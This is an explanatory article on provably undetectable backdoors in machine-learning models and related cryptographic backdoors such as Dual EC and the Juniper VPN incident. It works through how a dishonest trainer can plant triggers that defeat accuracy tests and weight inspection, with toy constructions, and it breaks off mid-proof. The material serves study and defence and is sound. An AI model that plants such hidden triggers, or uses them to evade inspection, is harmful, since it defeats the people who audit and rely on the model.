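# Cryptographically undetectable backdoors in machine learning models

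## What a backdoor is and what it means for one to be undetectable

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key control the model's output, while to everyone else, the model appears to work normally. Backdoors are a risk when one party trains a model and another relies on it. This is common because training is expensive and requires expertise, so many users hire someone to train a model or download one that is already trained.

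Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can hide certain backdoors so well that any efficient method of detecting them would also break cryptography that people trust. The proofs hold for particular kinds of model and inspection. In much of the later work, researchers try to extend them to models closer to networks trained in the ordinary way.

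### The loan classifier

Goldwasser and colleagues start with the example of a bank that wants a classifier to read a customer's name, age, income, address and requested loan amount, and output "approve" or "deny". The bank hires an outside company, which they call Snoogle, to train it. When the classifier arrives, the bank tests it on held-out data, which are applications that the bank kept back from training and for which it knows the right answer. Because accuracy is an average, the bank can estimate it from a sample. If the classifier gets 95% of a decent-sized sample right, the bank can be fairly sure that it will do about as well on future applicants of the same kind.

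But suppose Snoogle has built the classifier so that a certain rare pattern in the low-order digits of an application forces an approval. A customer who is turned down for $20,000 could then get the loan by asking for a slightly different sum. Snoogle can sell a "profile-cleaning" service that tells people which digits to change. The held-out applications almost certainly don't contain the pattern, so the measured accuracy is the same with or without the backdoor.

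The example is a bit too small to work literally. Two digits allow only a hundred combinations, so the bank would come across the right one by accident. The pattern has to be long enough that this never happens, and the input has to be large enough to hold it. An image has much more room for such a pattern than a five-field loan form.

### Train, Backdoor and Activate

The formal definition involves three algorithms. Train is the clean training algorithm, the honest procedure that the bank thinks it is paying for. It takes samples from a data distribution and returns a classifier h, which maps every input to +1 or −1 (approve or deny). Backdoor is what the dishonest trainer runs instead. It takes the same kind of data and returns a classifier h̃ together with a backdoor key bk. Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns a new input x′ that satisfies two conditions:

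- x′ lies within a fixed distance γ of x;
- h̃(x′) = −h̃(x), so the decision flips.

In a version for models that output a number between −1 and 1 instead of a yes or no, the key-holder chooses one of the two extremes, and Activate produces an input for which the model's output is close to it. All the algorithms also take a security parameter n, which the trainer can increase to make the backdoor harder to find, but a larger n requires larger inputs.

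For the backdoor to be hidden, the models that Backdoor produces must also look like the models that Train produces. If Train produces accurate classifiers, Backdoor must too, because otherwise the bank could tell them apart just by measuring accuracy. So inputs that trigger the backdoor must be vanishingly rare in natural data.

### The distinguishing game

Cryptographers define "look like" precisely using a game between a referee and a distinguisher, which is any algorithm meant to tell a backdoored model from a clean one.

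1. The referee flips a fair coin.
2. On heads the referee runs Train. On tails the referee runs Backdoor and keeps the key.
3. The referee gives the distinguisher access to the resulting model.
4. The distinguisher outputs 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean".

The distinguisher's advantage is |Pr[output 1 on a clean model] − Pr[output 1 on a backdoored model]|. An algorithm that ignores the model has advantage 0, and one that is always right has advantage 1. A player with a given advantage wins with probability at most 1/2 plus half that advantage (Laur, 2010, *Computational Indistinguishability*).

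If a detector flags 30% of backdoored models and 20% of clean ones, its advantage is 0.1 and it wins 55% of the time. Its verdict is poor evidence about any single model, but if the referee supplies a fresh model each round, a few hundred rounds are enough to show that the detector does better than chance.

Suppose a detector's only strategy is to guess the key. Ciampi, in *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, works through the matching case for encryption, where an attacker who tries t of the 2ⁿ possible keys wins with probability 1/2 + t/2ⁿ⁺¹. With a 128-bit key and 2⁶⁰ guesses (about a billion billion), the advantage is 2⁻⁶⁸, or roughly 3 in 10²¹. It would take roughly 2¹³⁶ rounds to distinguish the detector's results from chance.

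A function of n, rather than any single number, is negligible if, for every polynomial p, it eventually drops below 1/p(n) and stays there. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible because it drops below 1/n⁵ at n = 23 and eventually drops below 1/p(n) for every other polynomial p too. An advantage of 1/n is not negligible. At n = 1,000 it gives a distinguisher a win rate of 50.05%, which a few million rounds would be enough to distinguish from chance. A backdoor is undetectable, in the basic computational sense, if every polynomial-time distinguisher has negligible advantage.

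### Hard problems and proof by reduction

"Polynomial time" means that the running time stays below some fixed power of n, and it is the usual stand-in for "feasible". Ciampi calls the choice somewhat arbitrary. Its main advantage is that a polynomial number of polynomial-time steps still takes polynomial time, and a polynomial number of negligible chances still adds up to a negligible one. The drawback is that such theorems are about large n without specifying how large. Ciampi compares two negligible functions, 2 to the power −√n and n to the power −log n. The first eventually shrinks faster, but it only becomes smaller than the second once n exceeds 65,536. A theorem can therefore be true and still provide little assurance to an attacker or defender at the sizes they actually use.

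The time limit matters because cryptography rests on problems that are possible to solve but take too long. Its most basic ingredient is a one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to invert. Multiplying two large primes is the standard candidate, since nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would show that P ≠ NP, a famous open question in computer science. That question was still open in late November 2026, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported on talk of unpublished AI results. So the computational theorems are all conditional, with the form "if this problem is hard, then nobody can efficiently detect this backdoor."

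A reduction connects the two halves of that sentence. Consider the problem of telling whether a large table of numbers is pure random noise or noise with a faint pattern hidden in it. Assume that no polynomial-time algorithm has more than a negligible advantage at this. Now suppose Train fills the first layer of a network with pure noise, leaves that layer fixed, and fits the remaining weights to data. Suppose Backdoor does the same but with patterned noise, and uses the pattern as the key.

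Suppose somebody invents a detector that beats this backdoor. Then anyone can solve the table problem:

1. Install the table as the first layer of a network.
2. Fit the remaining weights as Train would.
3. Run the detector on the finished network and copy its answer.

The network is what Train would have produced if the table was pure noise, and what Backdoor would have produced if the table had a pattern. A detector that could tell the two kinds of network apart could therefore tell the two kinds of table apart with the same advantage. This contradicts the assumption that the table problem is hard, so no such detector exists. Goldwasser and colleagues follow this template with a problem whose hardness rests on lattices, which also underlie much of post-quantum encryption.

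The argument does not depend on how the detector works, so it covers any method that runs in polynomial time, including statistical tests on the weights, neural networks trained to spot backdoors, and methods that nobody has thought of yet.

### What the distinguisher gets to see

Step 3 of the game left "access" undefined. The bank's accuracy test is a very weak form of access, in which the tester learns only averages over the data, such as the expected error. Goldwasser and colleagues also define undetectability for that case, but their theorems concern testers with more access.

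A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient distinguisher succeeds when it can only choose inputs and see the model's outputs. "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives a toy example that needs no cryptography. The trainer splits the input's coordinates into n groups, picks n secret random bits, and adds a small circuit to the network. For each group, the circuit checks whether the number of non-negative entries is odd or even and compares the result with the secret bit. If all n comparisons match, the circuit overrides the network. Any given input activates the backdoor with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so when n is large, a tester who sends billions of queries will in practice never activate it. The key-holder can activate it from any starting input by flipping the sign of at most one entry per group, plus one more entry to choose the output. However, anyone who opens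 the model file can find the circuit and the secret bits in it.

A backdoor is white-box undetectable if no efficient distinguisher succeeds even with the full description of the model, weights included. The noise-filled first layer above is an example. The bank can read every weight and run whatever statistics it likes, and it still has no efficient way to tell patterned noise from the plain kind. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) gives the reason why this guarantee is strictly stronger: whatever a tester could learn by querying the model, a tester who holds the whole model can learn as well. (Elsewhere in the security literature "white-box" often describes what the attacker knows. Here it describes what the inspector sees.)

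Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* matches the two kinds of access to two kinds of customer. A company with no machine learning staff takes whatever network it gets and tests it on new data. A company that knows exactly which architecture and training procedure it wants, but lacks the computers, will look inside the network.

### Statistical closeness

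Both definitions limit the distinguisher's running time. Dropping that limit gives statistical undetectability, which is measured by total variation distance. For two distributions with densities ρ₀ and ρ₁, this distance is half the integral of |ρ₁(x) − ρ₀(x)|. Suppose a clean trainer picks one of four starting values with probability 25% each, while a dishonest trainer picks them with probabilities 30%, 20%, 25% and 25%. The differences are 5, 5, 0 and 0 percentage points, and half their sum is 5 points, so the distance is 0.05. The best strategy is to answer "backdoored" on seeing the first value, and its advantage is 30% − 25%, which is also 0.05. Laur shows that total variation distance always equals the largest advantage that any distinguisher can reach with unlimited computing power.

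Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, built a backdoor that meets a standard of this kind, for deep networks whose first layer is random. Their definition requires only that the distance tend to zero as the network grows, not that it be negligible. In their construction the distance is about √(m/n), where n is now the number of inputs to the first layer and m the number of outputs, and they describe a simple, fast test that achieves roughly that advantage. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the figure for a million inputs and a hundred outputs is 0.01, which means winning 50.5% of the time.

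So statistical undetectability in this sense holds against unlimited computing power, unlike the white-box kind, but it allows an edge that would count as detection under the computational definition. A 1% edge is close to useless to a bank with one model, though an auditor who could examine tens of thousands of independently trained models from the same supplier might be able to use it.

### Whether customers can copy the trick

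A customer who buys a doctored application from Snoogle might try to use it to doctor others without Snoogle's help. This is easy with the toy circuit, because one doctored input, plus knowledge of how the trainer drew the groups, reveals all the secret bits.

A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing backdoored inputs does not help anyone without the key to make new ones. The definition compares two attackers. One has only the model. The other also gets to choose inputs and receive doctored versions of them, as many as it can ask for in polynomial time. Their chances of producing a fresh pair of nearby inputs with different outputs may differ only negligibly. Goldwasser and colleagues use a comparison because a model may have weak spots that nobody planted, and no backdoor can stop an outsider from finding those. (The MIT lecture notes of Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026), in *Backdoors in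 ML Models*, use the same word for a simpler condition, namely that an outsider who has only the model cannot find such inputs.)

Digital signatures, which let one person sign messages and everyone else check them, give a non-replicable backdoor, because a valid signature on one message doesn't help anyone sign another. Non-replicability and undetectability are separate properties. In the lattice-based backdoor of 2022, which is white-box undetectable, Activate adds the key to the input, so anyone who sees an input before and after activation can subtract one from the other to recover the key.

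### Backdoors and ordinary adversarial examples

A doctored loan application is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed so that the model misjudges it. Bogdanov and colleagues call the two kinds of adversarial example sensitivity-based and invariance-based. In the sensitivity-based kind, a small change moves the output a lot, as when changing a few digits turns a refusal into an approval. In the invariance-based kind, a large change barely moves the output, so the classifier treats two very different applicants as nearly identical. The definition of Activate given earlier describes the sensitivity-based kind, but their backdoor produces the invariance-based kind.

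Honest networks also have adversarial examples, which raises the question of what a backdoor adds. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues give a geometric argument for why adversarial examples that exploit sensitivity to small changes are hard to avoid. Suppose inputs are strings of 10,000 independent random bits and the classifier is wrong on 1% of them. In so many dimensions, flipping a few hundred bits, a number on the order of the square root of the string's length, is enough to turn nearly any string into one the classifier gets wrong. The argument doesn't cover every input, and it assumes independent coordinates, which real images and loan records don't have.

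According to Goldwasser and colleagues, a planted backdoor needs far smaller input changes than ordinary adversarial examples do. For inputs with d coordinates, the change is on the order of d to any small fixed power instead of √d. With d = 10,000 and a power of one quarter, that comes to ten coordinates. A trainer can also plant a backdoor when the clean training algorithm is guaranteed to produce models with no adversarial examples. This makes robustness harder to certify. If Train is perfectly robust and Backdoor is undetectable relative to it, no efficient test can distinguish the robust classifiers from backdoored ones in which every input has an adversarial example.

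They also say that anyone can exploit natural adversarial examples, whereas planted ones require the key. Bogdanov and colleagues object that the 2022 proofs rule out detection by outsiders but leave open whether outsiders could find equally good adversarial examples without the key. To measure this, they use backdoor strength, the ratio of the strength of the key-holder's adversarial examples to that of the best ones an efficient outsider can find. A ratio above one means the key gives a real advantage. By their account, the lattice-based backdoor of 2022 scores below one, so an outsider can do better without the key than the key-holder does with it. If that is right, proving that a backdoor is undetectable does not by itself establish that the key gives its holder much advantage.

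### Undetected and undetectable

Earlier work used "stealthy" in a looser sense. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) poisoned the training data of a traffic-sign classifier by adding pictures with a trigger and a false label. The trained network classified stop signs with a sticker on them as speed-limit signs, while its accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point. The backdoor was stealthy in that the network would still pass the user's accuracy test. Researchers then developed detectors, followed by attacks designed to evade them. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) edited the weights directly instead of poisoning the data. It picked neurons that the network could do without, amplified their response to the trigger, and connected them to the desired output. On four datasets, the trigger worked at least 96% of the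 time and accuracy fell by about 3%. The backdoors also evaded many existing defences.

Hong and colleagues wrote that their method leaves no artifacts. Goldwasser and colleagues reply that this claim rests only on evading the detectors available at the time, without a definition of an artifact or a computationally hard problem to support it. They grant that some of the handcrafted backdoors may well be undetectable in the formal sense. But nobody knows whether they are, and a future detector might catch them all. Vaikuntanathan told Quanta Magazine that this situation "reminds me of the 1950s and 1960s in cryptography", when people built systems that seemed to work but had no theory to explain why.

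*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a result in the other direction for one large family of attacks, those whose trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of training examples. If a training run can install such a rule from a thousand labelled examples, a defender who has that many can learn the rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the poisoning fails. Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the rule's secret was a single position in the input, and both stayed at chance when recovering the secret amounted to a standard cryptographic problem.

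The result requires the defender to have labelled examples of triggers, which may be hard to get, and it concerns reconstructing a rule, which is a different task from noticing that a model has one. Still, it explains why the cryptographic constructions avoid poisoned labels and instead put the secret into the randomness of training or directly into the weights.

### Undetectable compared with what

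Undetectability is a relation between two training procedures, Train and Backdoor, rather than a property of a single model. A strange enough choice of Train makes it trivial to achieve. For example, Train could attach a signature checker to every model and throw the signing key away. A trainer who does the same but keeps the key has a backdoor that is perfectly undetectable relative to that Train, even to an inspector with unlimited computing power. But no bank would order a model built this way, so the theorem would be of little use to Snoogle.

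Real constructions can have a milder version of this problem. Some later backdoors rely on program obfuscation, which scrambles code so that nobody can follow it. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the honest models in those proofs must also contain obfuscated circuits.

The opposite difficulty arises with networks people use in practice. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) separates cases by whether the clean weights come from a known random distribution. If they do, as in a first layer of pure noise, whether the weights are noise is a well-posed question for the inspector. The weights of a pre-trained network come from a long training run, and nobody can write down their distribution. The definition still makes sense there, because one can always run the honest procedure and compare. But the reduction described earlier does not apply, because it puts a table of noise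 where a clean model has noise, and a fully trained network has no part that is pure noise.

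## Kleptography and the backdoored Dual EC random number generator

Cryptographers were studying backdoors that only their maker can use long before anyone proposed one for a neural network. Young and Yung named the subject in *Kleptography* (1997), a year after their first paper on it. They considered a sealed device whose manufacturer wants to steal its users' secrets. The device's outputs look normal but leak the secrets in a form that only the manufacturer can read.

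A simplified example uses a common way of agreeing on keys. In each session the device picks a secret number a and publishes A = gᵃ, where g is public and all arithmetic is modulo a large prime. Computing A from a is easy. Going back from A to a is the discrete logarithm problem, which is believed to be hard. A dishonest manufacturer can exploit this as follows:

1. The manufacturer picks a secret x and builds X = gˣ into the device.
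2. In the first session, the device picks a at random and publishes A = gᵃ, as it should.
3. In the second session, the device should pick a fresh random number. Instead it computes Xᵃ, puts it through a hash function (which turns any input into a random-looking number of fixed length), and uses the result as its secret.

Xᵃ and Aˣ are the same number, gᵃˣ. The manufacturer can therefore read A off the network, raise it to the power x, and hash the result to get the second session's secret. Anyone who opens the device will find X and the extra code, and will know there is a backdoor. But they can't use it on recorded traffic, because computing gᵃˣ from gᵃ and gˣ is also believed to be hard. In the terms of the previous section, the backdoor is black-box undetectable but not white-box undetectable.

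Russell, Tang and colleagues (2015), in *Cliptography*, credit Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway with showing in 2014 that such attacks work very generally against components that make random choices. In one simple method, the device and its manufacturer share a key that turns any output into a single bit. Whenever the device needs a random output, it keeps drawing until that bit matches the next bit of the user's secret. This takes two draws on average, so 128 outputs and about 256 draws leak a 128-bit secret key. An honest device could have produced each of these outputs. *Cliptography* compares the device with an honest "reference implementation", which plays the same role as the clean training algorithm for models.

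### How Dual EC works

The best-known suspected case is Dual EC, a pseudorandom number generator. Such an algorithm stretches a small amount of secret randomness into a long stream of random-looking numbers. Software uses these streams to make encryption keys, so anyone who can predict the stream can usually read the traffic. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, designed Dual EC, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made it a standard in 2006.

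Dual EC uses an elliptic curve, which here means the set of points (x, y) satisfying an equation like y² = x³ + ax + b modulo a prime. Adding two points by a fixed rule gives a third point on the curve, and multiplying a point P by a whole number s, written sP, means adding s copies of P together. Computing sP from s and P is fast even if s is 256 bits long. Recovering s from P and sP is another discrete logarithm problem, and the best published general methods for ordinary computers take about 2¹²⁸ steps on a 256-bit curve.

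The public parameters are the curve, usually one called P-256, and two points on it, P and Q. The secret state is a 256-bit number s. Writing x(·) for the x-coordinate of a point, the generator produces each block of output in two steps:

1. It computes x(sQ), drops the top 16 bits, and outputs the remaining 240.
2. It replaces s with x(sP).

Now suppose someone knows a number d such that P = dQ. From one output, they can guess the 16 missing bits and reconstruct the point sQ. Multiplying it by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, and the x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next state. From then on they can compute every output themselves. (An x-coordinate fixes a point only up to a choice between two mirror images, but both lead to the same next state.)

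Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* explains how a designer can come to know d. The designer picks a secret number e, publishes Q = eP, and computes d as the inverse of e modulo the number of points on the curve. Because the number of points is prime, some d exists for any P and Q, even honestly chosen ones, and the only difference is whether anybody knows it.

### A toy version

The curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17 is small enough to work through by hand. It has 19 points, counting a "zero" point. For the point P = (5, 1), the x-coordinates of P, 2P, 3P and so on up to 9P are 5, 6, 10, 3, 9, 16, 0, 13 and 7. The next nine multiples have the same x-coordinates in reverse order, and 19P is the zero point.

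The designer picks e = 4 and publishes Q = 4P = (3, 1). Since 4 × 5 = 20, which is 1 modulo 19, the secret is d = 5. In place of dropping 16 bits, this generator outputs only the last decimal digit of x(sQ). Starting from the secret state 2, it runs as follows:

| State s | x(sQ) | Output | Next state x(sP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 9 | 9 | 16 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

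The designer sees only the first two outputs, 3 and 9. An output of 3 means that x(sQ) was either 3 or 13, and both are x-coordinates of points on the curve. Multiplying (3, 1) by 5 gives (5, 1), which would make the next state 5. Multiplying (13, 7) by 5 gives (6, 3), which would make it 6. State 5 would output 5 next, and state 6 would output 9. The second output was 9, so the state was 6, and the designer can predict the next two outputs, 0 and 6.

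An outsider could find d = 5 here by trying at most 18 values. On P-256 there are about 2²⁵⁶ values to try, and even the fastest published method is far too slow to be practical.

### The attack at full size

With 16 missing bits, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to complete an output. About half of them are x-coordinates of points on the curve, which leaves around 33,000 candidates. The attacker tests them one at a time against the next block of output, as in the toy version, and on average finds the right one halfway through.

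The difficulty of this attack on real software depends on how much raw output the software reveals. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, describe tests that they and others ran on libraries for TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. A TLS server sends some random numbers unencrypted and uses others to make its keys. Nobody outside the design process is known to have d for the official points, so the researchers substituted their own. With 16 processors, they broke a connection from one version of RSA Security's BSAFE library in at most 2.4 seconds. Another version took up to 64 minutes because it revealed only 28 bytes of a block instead of 30, which left 32 bits to guess. The slowest case with a fixed time limit, in Microsoft's library, took about three hours.

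### Warnings, leaks and withdrawal

In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop that July, where the point Q came from. Johnson answered that Q was "(in essence) the public key for some random private key." That private key is the secret that opens the backdoor. Johnson added that someone could instead generate Q in a standard public way, but that the NSA had vetoed this and told him not to discuss it publicly. According to Bernstein and colleagues, two employees of the company Certicom had also worked out the attack by January 2005.

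NIST published the standard in June 2006 anyway. An appendix explained how to generate alternative points, but NIST recommended against using them and refused to certify products that did. Other researchers had already objected that Dual EC's output was measurably biased. The obvious fix was to output far fewer bits per step, which would also have closed the backdoor, but NIST did not make this change.

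A revision in March 2007 made the backdoor more useful. The 2006 version let software mix extra input into the state before each request. When it did, an attacker who had seen only one block of output could not compute the next state from it. The revision added another state update at the end of each request, before any new input was mixed in, so the attacker could compute that state from one block. The attacker still had to guess the extra input to predict later output, but this input is often something simple like the time. The official reason for the change was to protect past outputs if somebody stole the current state. Bernstein and colleagues argue that a simpler change would have protected them better without helping an attacker.

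In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft presented the attack publicly at the Crypto conference. They showed that whoever chose the points could have a backdoor, but did not claim that anyone did. NIST told one critic that it had no evidence that anyone held the secret numbers, and it kept the algorithm. Dozens of commercial libraries offered Dual EC, and it was the default in BSAFE, although most academic cryptographers considered it defunct.

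On 5 September 2013 the New York Times, ProPublica and the Guardian reported on documents that Edward Snowden had leaked. According to the Times, classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST then withdrew its recommendation, and in December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make Dual EC the default in BSAFE. *Draft Special Publication 800-90A Revision 1, Recommendation for Random Number Generation* (April 2014) proposed deleting the algorithm, and NIST announced the final version without it in 2015. The affair led NIST to review how it develops cryptographic standards.

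Nobody has publicly shown that the NSA knows d. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in 2014 that the agency wanted the generator for its own use and was happy for everyone else to choose other points. That account fits badly with the certification rule, which pushed everyone else towards the NSA's points. The case against Dual EC is strong, but it rests on leaked memos, emails and payments, because the mathematics shows only that a key exists.

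### Juniper and the substituted point

In October 2008, Juniper Networks added Dual EC to ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen VPN devices, using its own Q instead of NIST's. In December 2015, it announced that an internal code review had found unauthorised code that could let an attacker decrypt VPN connections.

Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2016), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, examined the software to find out how. Their later account, *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (2018), traces the change to 2012, when someone who had gained access to Juniper's source code replaced Q, along with the expected answer in a self-test that would otherwise have failed. The intruder presumably knew the d for the new point, which remained in official releases for about three years.

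As a safeguard, Juniper's ScreenOS was supposed to feed Dual EC's output into a different generator, X9.31, and release only X9.31's output. But both routines used the same loop counter. The routine that called Dual EC set the counter to 32, and the X9.31 loop ran only while the counter was at most 31, so by default it never ran and ScreenOS sent out raw Dual EC output. In the same 2008 release, the random values that the device sent unencrypted grew from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker needs at least about 26 bytes for the search to be feasible, so the old length would have prevented the attack. As far as the researchers could tell, Juniper's own engineers made all of these changes.

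To confirm the attack, the researchers bought a Juniper device, installed a Q whose d they knew, and decrypted individual VPN connections from recorded traffic. They point out that ScreenOS's output under the intruder's Q was indistinguishable from its output under Juniper's, so no test of the output could have revealed the swap. An accredited laboratory had certified the software without noticing that X9.31 never ran. Juniper's first fix was to restore its own Q, though it has never explained how it generated that point.

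Dual EC is sometimes described as a "nobody but us" backdoor, the NSA's phrase for a weakness that only its creator can exploit. Juniper's case shows the limits of this idea, because the intruder created their own backdoor by changing one constant, without having to learn anyone else's key.

### The unexplained seeds of the NIST curves

Dual EC made people more suspicious of other constants that came from the NSA. P-256 and its related curves, which NIST published in 2000, have equations of the form y² = x³ − 3x + b modulo a prime. The value of b comes from hashing a seed, and the NSA supplied the seeds without saying where they came from. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) explains the worry that, although almost every b should be safe, an insider might know of a rare kind that isn't.

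This backdoor would rely on a weak curve, whereas the one in Dual EC needs a strong curve so that outsiders can't compute d. A hash function stops a designer from choosing b directly, but the designer can keep trying seeds until one produces a weak curve. So it matters how many seeds the designer could have tried.

Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who generated the seeds, recalled hashing a joking English sentence but had forgotten the wording. Years of guessing failed to find it, and in 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for the answer. A team at Anthropic claimed the bounty in October 2026. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) summarizes the answer as "It's just timestamps".

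Valsorda (2026) reproduced the result in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, initialized with the time on the computer's clock. The program took 20 bytes at a time as a candidate seed and rejected any candidate whose curve failed certain checks. For P-256, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the published seed was the 1,842nd candidate.

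This leaves little room for cheating. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds. If the NSA could have picked any of them and then any of the first 16 acceptable curves, it would have had about a billion options, or 30 bits of freedom. The most detailed proposal for how the NSA might have planted a weak curve, by Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange, needed 70 bits.

The procedure yields roughly twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody knows why the program skipped the others. Valsorda's figure of 16 curves per starting time is meant to allow for this generously. The finding rules out a search for a very rare weakness, though Cook goes further and says that it exonerates the curves. A search could still have found a weakness shared by one curve in a million, but researchers have had more than 25 years to notice one that common.

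### Taking away the designer's freedom

One remedy is to use constants chosen for reasons everyone can see, such as hashes of the digits of π, which the designers of the Brainpool curves used in 2005. This would have worked especially well for Dual EC. If Q comes from a hash, the designer doesn't know d, and trying a billion different hashes barely helps, because finding d is infeasible for each one.

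Deriving constants from a familiar number such as π works less well for curves, because the designer only has to try candidates until one is weak. *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) models the problem as a game in which a central authority can publish any curve whose supporting data the public will accept. Sabotage is easier when the public is less demanding. A designer can choose between π and e, between hash functions, and between ways of writing the digits, and defend each choice as natural. Twenty such choices with two options each give about a million different curves.

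Another remedy is to avoid relying on any single component. Russell and colleagues call their approach cliptography because it aims to clip the power of kleptographic attacks. A tester can check a deterministic component against its specification because each input has one right answer, but a random component has many acceptable answers, and a dishonest designer can hide a message in the choice among them. It therefore helps to keep the part that makes random choices small and separate, and to process its output with components that a tester can check. An overview of the work, also called *Cliptography*, applies such methods to random number generators, digital signatures and public-key encryption.

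The simplest precaution of this kind for an existing generator is to hash each output before anyone outside sees it. The attack on Dual EC needs most of x(sQ), which the hash hides. Checkoway and colleagues suggest hashing, along with using separate generators for public values and secret keys, so that seeing one stream doesn't help predict the other. Neither precaution is guaranteed to work. A designer who knows which hash will be used can apply the redrawing trick to the hashed output. Juniper's second generator was a precaution of the same kind, and it failed because of a shared loop counter.

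### How far the parallel with models goes

Model backdoors in which a dishonest trainer tampers with a random first layer closely resemble Dual EC. In both cases, the dishonest party replaces numbers that should be random with numbers made from a secret, and only someone with the secret can exploit them. Dual EC is better hidden in one respect. If the designer picks e at random, Q = eP is a uniformly random point whether the designer keeps e or destroys it. An inspector with unlimited computing power could work out d, but still couldn't tell from Q whether anyone else had it. The same inspector could detect the pattern in a tampered first layer.

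Dual EC differs from a backdoored network in what an inspector can learn from the design. Shumow and Ferguson could see from the published standard alone that whoever chose the points could hold a key. A cautious user could reject Dual EC for that reason alone and choose one of the other generators in the same NIST document, all of which were much faster. A bank that orders a network with a random first layer gets no such warning, because an honest trainer's network has the same design and just as many unexplained numbers.

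Dual EC's constants were also few and widely shared. A single public explanation of how Q was chosen would have settled whether there was a backdoor for everyone who used NIST's points. Model trainers, by contrast, usually draw new random numbers for each model, so a customer would need a separate assurance for every training run.

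## The digital-signature backdoor, which fits any model

The simplest way to backdoor a model, described by Goldwasser and colleagues, is to leave the honestly trained model unchanged and attach a circuit that checks every input for a secret pattern and overrides the model's answer when it finds one. This works on any classifier and requires no training data or control over the training run, so anyone who can edit the finished model file could do it, much as Juniper's intruder only had to edit a constant. But the backdoor is hidden only from people who query the model, and someone who opens the file can see the circuit.

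### The checksum version

The construction starts from the toy circuit described earlier, which checks the parity of each of n groups of coordinates (1 for an odd number of non-negative entries, 0 for an even number) against a secret bit. If the check passes, the network outputs the sign of one coordinate that the trainer picked in advance; otherwise, a switch at the end of the network outputs the honest answer.

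Suppose there are twelve coordinates in three groups of four, and the secret bits are 1, 1 and 0. An input whose groups contain 3, 2 and 1 non-negative entries has parities 1, 0 and 1. The first group already matches, so the key-holder flips the sign of one entry in each of the other two. To choose the output as well, the key-holder sets the sign of the output coordinate before correcting the parities. This takes at most n + 1 sign flips. Flipping a sign doesn't change an entry's magnitude, so the changes are tiny if the key-holder picks entries close to zero.

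This backdoor is easy to copy because the circuit checks for the pattern with the same secret that the key-holder uses to make it. A customer who knows the groups needs only one doctored input to copy it. A customer who doesn't know them needs more, but every doctored input satisfies the same n linear equations modulo 2, so somewhat more examples than there are coordinates are typically enough to recover the equations.

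### Digital signatures

Digital signatures separate recognising from making. A signature scheme consists of three algorithms:

- Gen produces a secret signing key sk and a public verification key vk.
- Sign takes sk and a message m, and returns a signature σ.
- Verify takes vk, m and σ, and accepts or rejects.

RSA, one of the oldest schemes, shows how this is possible. In a toy version, the verification key is the pair (33, 3), and a signature is valid if its cube leaves the message as remainder after division by 33. The signing key is 7. To sign the message 4, the signer computes 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves remainder 16. To verify, anyone can compute 16³ = 4,096, which leaves remainder 4. Finding the 7 requires factoring 33 into 3 × 11, which is easy here but infeasible for the numbers of several hundred digits that real systems use. (Real systems also hash the message first, because otherwise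 a forger could pick a signature and work out which message it fits.)

The security definition gives the forger the verification key vk and signatures on any messages it requests. The forger wins by producing any valid message-signature pair it did not receive, even a second signature on a message that was already signed. A scheme is strongly unforgeable if every polynomial-time forger has a negligible chance of winning. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist, so this backdoor requires only about the weakest assumption in cryptography.

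### The full rule

The trainer treats each input as a string of bits with three parts, (w, y, σ). The last part is as long as a signature, y is a single bit, and w is everything else. If h is the honest model, the backdoored model h̃ follows this rule:

- If σ is a valid signature of (w, y), output (−1)ʸ.
- Otherwise, output h(w, y, σ), exactly as before.

The backdoor key is the signing key. To get a loan approved, Snoogle leaves w unchanged, sets y = 0, signs (w, 0), and overwrites the last part of the input with the signature. The model then outputs (−1)⁰ = +1, which means "approve". If signatures are n bits long, at most n + 1 bits of the input change.

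Because the signature covers w, and each application has its own w, each application needs its own signature. If Snoogle signed only y, a customer could copy the signature from one approved application onto any other.

### Why testing finds nothing

Suppose some distinguisher can tell h̃ from h by querying, with advantage ε. The two models give identical answers until the distinguisher sends an input that contains a valid signature, so it must send one with probability at least ε. Anyone could then use it to forge signatures:

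1. Take a verification key whose signing key is unknown.
2. Train an honest model and attach a verifier that uses this key.
3. Run the distinguisher, answer its queries with this model, and check each query for a valid signature.
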